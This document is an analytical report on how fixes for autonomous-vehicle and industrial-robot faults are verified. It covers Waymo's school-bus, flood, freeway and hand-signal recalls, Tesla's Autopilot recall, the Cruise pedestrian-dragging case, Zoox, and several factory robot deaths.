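The defect may not explain all 19 of Austin's violations. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, the earliest from 25 September, so at least seven of the violations either had another cause or were never matched to it. The district's footage starts on 19 August, about a month before Waymo deployed the release broadly. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

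### Violations after the fix

Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that a Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 1 December whose signals had been on for nearly a minute. Waymo had finished the installation two weeks earlier, and the Safety Board decided on the recall the next day, 2 December. On 19 December, another Waymo car drove through the opposite lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

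In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, which put the total at 24 by mid-January. The most recent violation in news reports was on 25 March 2026 (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*).

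The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order companies to act, opened an inquiry in January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives its preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide Austin street. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did.

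The November remedy could not have prevented this. The car had stopped correctly and was not making way for anyone. It failed because the agent gave a wrong answer and the software accepted it, despite having enough evidence of a school bus to stop and query the agent. A safer design might let an agent's advice keep the car waiting, but not release it while its own sensor data is inconclusive. That would sometimes leave a taxi stuck behind a parked bus, which is a much smaller problem.

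It isn't known how many of the other later incidents involved remote assistance. Koopman argues that the recall's explanation doesn't fit many of the videos, in which the car didn't visibly slow down. Waymo told the Senate in February that it was collecting data with the district on different lighting patterns, which suggests that its engineers were also checking whether the cars recognise the lights. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspects a shift towards end-to-end learning. This is speculation, though a change to the prediction method is compatible with it.

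The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. The query will examine whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

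The agency's reason was that a majority of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. This sounds damning, but its meaning depends on how long NHTSA kept counting. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks, in which the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles. If nearly all the earlier incidents date from those weeks, and the total splits almost evenly before and after the fix, the result could be either of these:

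| If the count ends in | School weeks after the fix | Miles in those weeks | Incidents per mile after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | About 6 | 15 million | 20% higher than before |
| Early November 2026 | About 35 | 105 million | More than 80% lower |

The mileages are estimated from the fleet's growth, and miles only roughly track encounters with buses. Still, "majority" could describe either a useless fix or a fairly good one.

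The public counts are inconclusive. If NHTSA included all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must know of at least 20 later incidents, while news reports describe only six or seven in Austin. But NHTSA may have counted differently. Its summary lists only eight Austin citations and marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

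### Waymo's defence and the district's

Waymo says that the defect caused no collisions, that its cars handle school buses better than people do, and that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses about 42 million times a year. The Verge reports 61 deaths from such passing between 2000 and 2023. If the estimate holds for the whole period, that is about one death per 16 million passes, so a few dozen violations would almost certainly cause no deaths even if the cars drove badly. The figures also support Waymo to some extent, because they suggest that each violation was very unlikely to kill anyone.

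The comparison with human drivers is harder to judge. Koopman divides Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by a local fleet of 200 cars, which gives a rate of 12%, and estimates about 1% for everyone else. But a Waymo taxi was driving about 1,000 miles a week, while an ordinary American car covers perhaps 220. Per mile, Waymo's rate was a little under three times that of other drivers, or about five times if the district's 7,000 violations by all drivers cover a full year and not one term. The estimate doesn't account for when or where the cars drove. It is too rough to show that Waymo was worse than human drivers, but it doesn't support the claim that Waymo was better.

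About 98% of the drivers Austin cited in the autumn term were not cited again. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so the fleet looks more like a single repeat offender. But a fix that works would stop the violations across the fleet at once, whereas a ticket can't do that for all human drivers.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. It said the November changes had already made its cars better than human drivers around buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Cummings thought a pause would stop Waymo's service for only about an hour and a half a day, but the district's hours add up to more than eight, including both rush hours.

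Waymo could have taken the less disruptive step of routing its cars away from active school bus stops while it worked on the problem. School districts publish their bus stops and times, and Koopman notes that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. The restriction would have been well justified from October, when the engineers knew the cause and the cars still had the fault, and again in December, when the violations continued. There is no public sign that Waymo tried it.

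### A test that could have caught the fault

In *Written Testimony* to the Senate, Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, said that specialists assess the company's software by 12 methods, a committee of senior leaders combines their findings, and the Safety Board makes the final decision. No software update goes out without this review. The testing company TÜV SÜD had also audited Waymo's safety case programme and found that it followed ISO 15026, a standard for such cases. That audit covered procedures, so it doesn't show that a particular release is sound.

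A regression test that simulated school bus stops from start to finish was the most likely to catch this fault. The new release would control the car from its approach until the bus turned off its lights, and engineers would look for any stop where the car waited under the old release but drove off under the new one. Testing the prediction method alone would not have revealed the problem, nor would a scenario that ended once the car had stopped.

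Exposing the fault might not have taken many simulated stops. Peña told an Austin television station that Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the total was 5,000 and the encounters were spread evenly over about 3,000 cars, the 200 cars in Austin met about 330 buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they failed about once every 220 buses. By the 3/n rule, about 660 realistic simulated stops would have had a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. The simulated traffic would have needed to include whatever caused the software to classify the car as being in the way.

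Shadow running suits this fault unusually well, because both releases would be handling the same bus, and it would be easy to detect automatically if the new one planned to drive off while the lights were flashing. A small first stage of a rollout would have been less reliable, since one per cent of the fleet would meet about 50 buses a week and have only about a 20% chance of failing at even one of them. Waymo may have run some of these tests, but the public filings don't describe what it tested before the August release.

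### Evidence that the remedy works

The most useful figure would be the number of failures per encounter with a stopped school bus, for each release. At 5,000 encounters a week, six weeks without a failure would put the rate below one in 10,000. Someone would have to check Waymo's logs against footage from the buses to include encounters that the cars missed. Engineers should also replay every recorded violation, with variations, and confirm that the update doesn't make the cars wait for buses that have switched off their lights.

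Waymo's strongest published evidence is the lack of citations since March. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from then until early November. If the district was still reviewing its footage and issuing citations as before, the 3/n rule puts the current rate there below one every seven weeks, which would be a large improvement. However, the report of no citations comes from Waymo, and it is weak evidence about places where buses have no cameras.

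It also doesn't show that the recall remedy worked. Waymo was still developing fixes in February, and a later release may have solved what the November release did not. NHTSA's query concerns the remedy Waymo filed in December, which could have been inadequate even if the cars are fine today.

NHTSA has already asked for most of what it needs. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, told Waymo to report how often each car had met a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. It also asked about the role of remote assistance, all related tests, and every relevant design change since March 2020. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January 2026, but companies can ask to keep such material confidential. In the public copy of Waymo's reply to similar questions in a separate investigation, the space after a question about how often its cars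 had driven through school zones is blank. NHTSA could ask Waymo to publish only its failure rate per school bus encounter before and after 17 November 2025, which would reveal almost nothing about how the software works.

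## Other recalls and accident investigations

Waymo tried to fix its school bus fault with new software and kept its cars running near the buses. Companies and regulators have handled other faults by keeping vehicles off certain roads, adding warnings for drivers or suspending a company's permits. In most of these cases, the company responsible for the fault also decided when it was fixed.

### Flooded roads

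On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it away, though nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo imposed new operating limits the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, all of which had the new limits from the first day.

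This interim remedy changed the ODD but not the driving software. Waymo's filing defines the recalled product as the driving system before the operational changes of 20 April, so software that counted as defective under the old limits counted as provisionally repaired once those limits changed.

It is easy to check from trip logs whether any car used a road barred under such a restriction, but the logs don't show whether Waymo barred the right roads. A cloudburst or a burst water main can flood a road that wasn't forecast to flood, and a car that met the water might still slow down and drive in.

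The final remedy is probably harder to design. The car in San Antonio had detected the water, so the fault lay in how it responded. If engineers made the taxis stop for every possible flood, they would stop in fast traffic whenever rain left a shallow puddle across the lane. The software has to judge the water's depth from a surface that mostly reflects the sky, and engineers have to test it on harmless puddles as well as floods.

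On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file an amended report describing the remedy. There seems to be no public sign of a final remedy by early December, more than seven months after the event, so the restriction is apparently still the only measure in place.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in spring 2026, and again in autumn after the company had installed a fix.

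| Date in 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it improves how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | None listed | Waymo installs new software and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
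| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Waymo issues an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off lanes | California bars Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then leaves freeways everywhere |

The spring events led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different fixes and tests, because a car with the first might detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard, while a car with the second would not identify the lane as closed. Waymo did not state how many events involved each fault. It also left the form's separate field for the cause blank, as it did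 for the flood recall.

The June software addressed both problems. It recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo disclosed no tests, pass marks or results for the remedy, and the federal form has no question about how a company knows its remedy works. In the earlier version of its report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised little more than better performance in and around construction zones. It added the software changes and the dates in the amended version of 2 July.

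Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last driverless car had the new software. It could easily have kept the cars still without it on surface streets until they were updated, but the filing contains no statement that it did.

The autumn incidents led to another recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the recall's account of the eight incidents, the update of 6 November and the three cars that entered closed lanes afterwards. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an incursion by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, which would be before the update. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 9 November from the recall documents, and that date also fits the account in KQED's *‘Hazard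 to Public Safety’*. The update therefore probably failed to prevent a repeat within three days.

It is harder to tell whether the June remedy had any effect. At a rate of eight incidents in 37 days, there would have been about 21 in the 14 weeks between the resumption of freeway driving and the end of September. If there were none in those weeks, something got worse in October, perhaps because of a new release, more freeway driving or more roadworks. If the recall's list simply starts on 1 October, the June software may never have worked well. Waymo has the freeway mileage and the list of earlier incidents that would help settle the question.

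The incursions also came in groups. Seven cars made the same mistake on 18 May, and the 13 events of April and May happened on only three dates. The 3/n rule applies only to independent trials, so a test programme should count closures rather than cars. To show that the software enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures without an incursion. At 20 closures a night, that would take five months. Sending 100 cars past 30 closures would produce the same number of passes but much weaker evidence.

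**Reopening the freeways.** In June, Waymo could decide for itself when to return to freeways, but California's DMV will now keep its restriction in place until the company demonstrates effective corrective action, according to KQED. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency has given no timeline, and it doesn't seem to have published a standard for how reliable the cars must be.

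Having an outside agency decide is an improvement, but the DMV's decision applies only in California. Waymo's pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin is voluntary, so the company could return to freeways there while the DMV is still reviewing its evidence. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which is a sensible way to collect that evidence. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo is also working on the final remedy for 26E086 and says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

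Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, 19 November, for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The case closely resembles the earlier example of a truck hiding a school bus's lights. Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A good recheck would hide the officer for different lengths of time and behind different vehicles, and would include cases where the officer had finished and walked away.

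### Warnings for Tesla drivers

In December 2023, after a two-year investigation by NHTSA, Tesla issued a recall over drivers' inattention while using Autopilot, its driver assistance system. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Michigan Public's *Tesla recalls nearly all vehicles sold in US* (2023) reports that the software update for more than 2 million cars added warnings and alerts, and limited where basic versions of Autopilot could operate.

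In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall update was enough. The agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars with the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

NHTSA also tested the cars itself, which produced much more informative evidence. With the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began. Interpreting this result doesn't require a mileage figure. If the warnings start no earlier than before, earlier warnings can't be making drivers safer in that condition. The test required only two versions of the software and one well-chosen situation, so it was a fairly simple way to check a remedy.

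The agency was also concerned that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it, as Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reports. The recall was meant for drivers who dislike being told to watch the road, and they are probably the least likely to opt in.

By 28 January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result for the query after more than two and a half years.

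The agency reached a decision sooner on another Tesla feature, which lets an owner move the car remotely. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that Tesla's updates improved how cars detect obstacles, recognise a blocked camera and respond to moving objects such as gates. Engineers can test whether a car stops for a gate by putting one in front of it, but testing whether a warning makes drivers attentive takes longer, because people need time to get used to the warning or learn to silence it without looking up.

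### Cruise loses its permits

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, because a stationary car blocks traffic and other vehicles may hit it. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and the software had wrongly classified this collision as one. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. The accident therefore involved both a perception failure and a rule that was dangerous whenever perception failed in this way. A human driver who had just run someone over would stay put,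 even without knowing exactly where the victim was.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had tried to play the full video but that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. Cruise also left it out of its written crash reports to NHTSA.

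The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger of the vehicles and misrepresentation by the company. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The omission matters beyond this accident because Waymo's recall reports, like Cruise's crash reports, are the manufacturer's own account of what happened. The DMV eventually obtained the full video of the San Francisco accident. An authority that can't compare a report with video or sensor logs has to trust the company. The most useful lesson from Cruise may therefore be that investigators should ask for the complete recording before they hear the company's explanation.

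Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a similar collision. It estimated that such a crash, with a risk of serious injury, could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving as far as Waymo's does now would have one every three weeks to six months. A fault that would probably never show up in a small test fleet can therefore occur regularly after the fleet has grown for a few years.

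Cruise returned to supervised driving in some cities but never resumed its driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Suspending the permits removed the danger from the streets more completely than any software update could, but it also meant that nobody learned from driverless service whether the remedy worked.

### Zoox, and a child struck in Santa Monica

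A similar weakness appeared at Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, in May 2025. An electric-scooter rider ran into one of its taxis in San Francisco and fell beside it. The taxi started to move again, then stopped without touching the rider a second time. Zoox recalled its software to keep its vehicles from moving when a person might be very close. A recall obliges only the manufacturer of the defective product, so after the Cruise accident no other company had to prove that its cars would stay still beside someone on the ground.

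In July 2026 Zoox issued another software recall because smoke could confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how their vehicles respond in emergencies. Smoke belongs in tests of both perception and planning because it hides objects and often means that firefighters are nearby.

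It can be hard to decide whether a collision reveals a fault. In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, for example, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. The collision happened during school drop-off, within two blocks of an elementary school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. As in Waymo's reconstructed crashes, the comparison assumes that the human driver arrives at the same speed as the car, so it compares only their reactions.

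According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA will also examine whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at that hour, and what it did after the impact (investigation PE26001). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a slightly slower car, traveling at 15 miles per hour, would have stopped before it reached the child if it had braked equally hard from the same point. The Waymo car may therefore have been driving slightly too fast even if it reacted faster than any person could.

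The NTSB is also investigating, and neither agency has announced a conclusion. There is no recall and no publicly announced remedy. If NHTSA decides the car should have driven more slowly, engineers could lower its speed around schools without retraining anything, and outsiders could check the change with a speed gun.

### Robot accidents in factories

In November 2023 an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a produce distribution centre in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run that sensor problems had already delayed. The robot's arm pushed him against a conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest. According to press reports, police suspected the robot had misidentified him as a box.

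That phrase suggests that a learned vision system misclassified a person, but a much simpler device, such as a light beam that signals "box" whenever anything blocks it, would make the same error. The early reports did not identify the technology, so the incident is weak evidence about learned components. With either technology, the more serious problem was that a powered arm could move while someone was within its reach. A separate safety function should have stopped the arm regardless of what the picking system detected.

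Police said they would investigate the people responsible for safety at the site. There seems to be no widely available English account of what they concluded, what the centre changed or who rechecked the robot.

In June 2016, Regina Elsea, 20, was working at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Alabama, when a sensor fault stopped a robotic station. She and three colleagues went inside to clear the fault. Nobody had locked off the power, and the machine restarted. A robot arm crushed her against another machine.

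OSHA found that Ajin had not used its procedures for isolating machines during repairs and proposed penalties of about $2.5 million for the company and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over the death. The court imposed a $500,000 fine, $1 million in restitution and three years of probation, during which an outside auditor had to oversee a safety compliance plan. None of Waymo's recalls has so far given an outside party a similar continuing responsibility for checking the remedy.

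The findings concerned power isolation and did not report any role for learned software. The arm restarted because the fault had cleared and the station still had power. Padlocking the power switch off would have prevented the death, and a perfect person detector might have too.

In July 1984, a worker at a die-casting plant in Michigan entered a robot's working area, apparently to clean up scrap metal, and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated his death and recommended fences with gates that stop the robot when someone opens them, and enough clearance around every moving part. NIOSH can't order employers to follow its advice, and its recommendations reached other factories only through the warning it published. The robot followed a fixed program, and learned components didn't become common in factories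 until decades later.

**Checks after a factory accident.** When OSHA finds a violation, the employer must normally certify that it has corrected the hazard. For a wilful violation, it must also supply evidence, such as photographs or receipts for new guards. OSHA may inspect the site again. This works reasonably well for a missing fence, because an inspector can see whether one has been installed.

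A photograph can't show that a retrained detector now recognises kneeling people, so the employer would depend on test results from a supplier that may have no direct duty to OSHA. NHTSA can use a recall to reach every vehicle with the same defective software, but the United States has no comparable public recall system for industrial robots. If the supplier corrects the software at one factory and doesn't warn its other customers, they may keep using the old version.

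These three investigations are too few to represent robot accidents in general, and court, police and workplace records contain many others. None established that a learned component caused the death. This is only weak evidence that no learned component was at fault, because investigators usually have good reason to concentrate on guards and power switches and may never ask which version of a model was running.

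### The cases compared

| Case | How the fault came to light | Interim measure | Final remedy | Who verified it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | Flood swept a car away | Limits on times and places from the same day | Apparently none yet | No final remedy to verify | Restriction apparently still in place |
| Waymo, construction zones, June recall | 13 events in April and May 2026 | Freeway driving restricted twice | New software and closure information | Waymo | At least 11 more events, a California ban and another recall |
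| Waymo, hand signals | Collision after an obstruction hid an officer | None reported | Software update by 6 November 2026 | Waymo | Too early to judge |
| Tesla Autopilot | NHTSA investigation of crashes | None reported | More warnings and some limits on use | Tesla, then NHTSA tests | Recall query, with no published result found |
| Cruise | Taxi dragged a pedestrian | Permits suspended, fleet halted | Software that keeps the car stationary | Cruise, with regulators overseeing it | Driverless service never resumed |
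| Zoox, scooter rider | Taxi moved beside a fallen rider | None reported | Software update | Zoox | No public test of the remedy found |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Collision with a child | None reported | None announced | NHTSA and NTSB still investigating | Open |
| Goseong, South Korea | Worker's death | No public account found | No public account found | No public account found | Police investigation, outcome unclear |
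| Ajin USA | Worker's death | No public account found | Safety compliance plan | Outside auditor, under a court order | Guilty plea and three years' probation |
| Michigan die-casting plant | Worker's death | No public account found | NIOSH recommended gates and clearances | No public recheck found | Warning to other employers |

These cases became public because someone was hurt, a video spread or a regulator stepped in, so they are not a random sample. Failed remedies are easier to find than successful ones, which lead to no second investigation and usually no further news. If a company fixed 50 faults in a year and two of the fixes failed, outsiders might hear about only those two. Waymo appears most often partly because it has far more driverless cars on American roads than its competitors and because federal law requires it to publish its defects.

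The cases therefore can't provide a success rate for recalls or show that one company's fixes are worse than another's. They do show that a company can restrict thousands of cars within a day. They also show that the same kind of incident can happen again a few months after a company installs new software in every car, and that a regulator can find with a simple test that an update made no measurable difference in the condition tested.

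The cases provide the least information about retraining. Waymo's filings describe better recognition and different priorities, but they don't specify whether engineers retrained a model, edited a rule or did both. An investigator would have to ask Waymo which it did to judge whether a fix is likely to have disturbed other behaviour.
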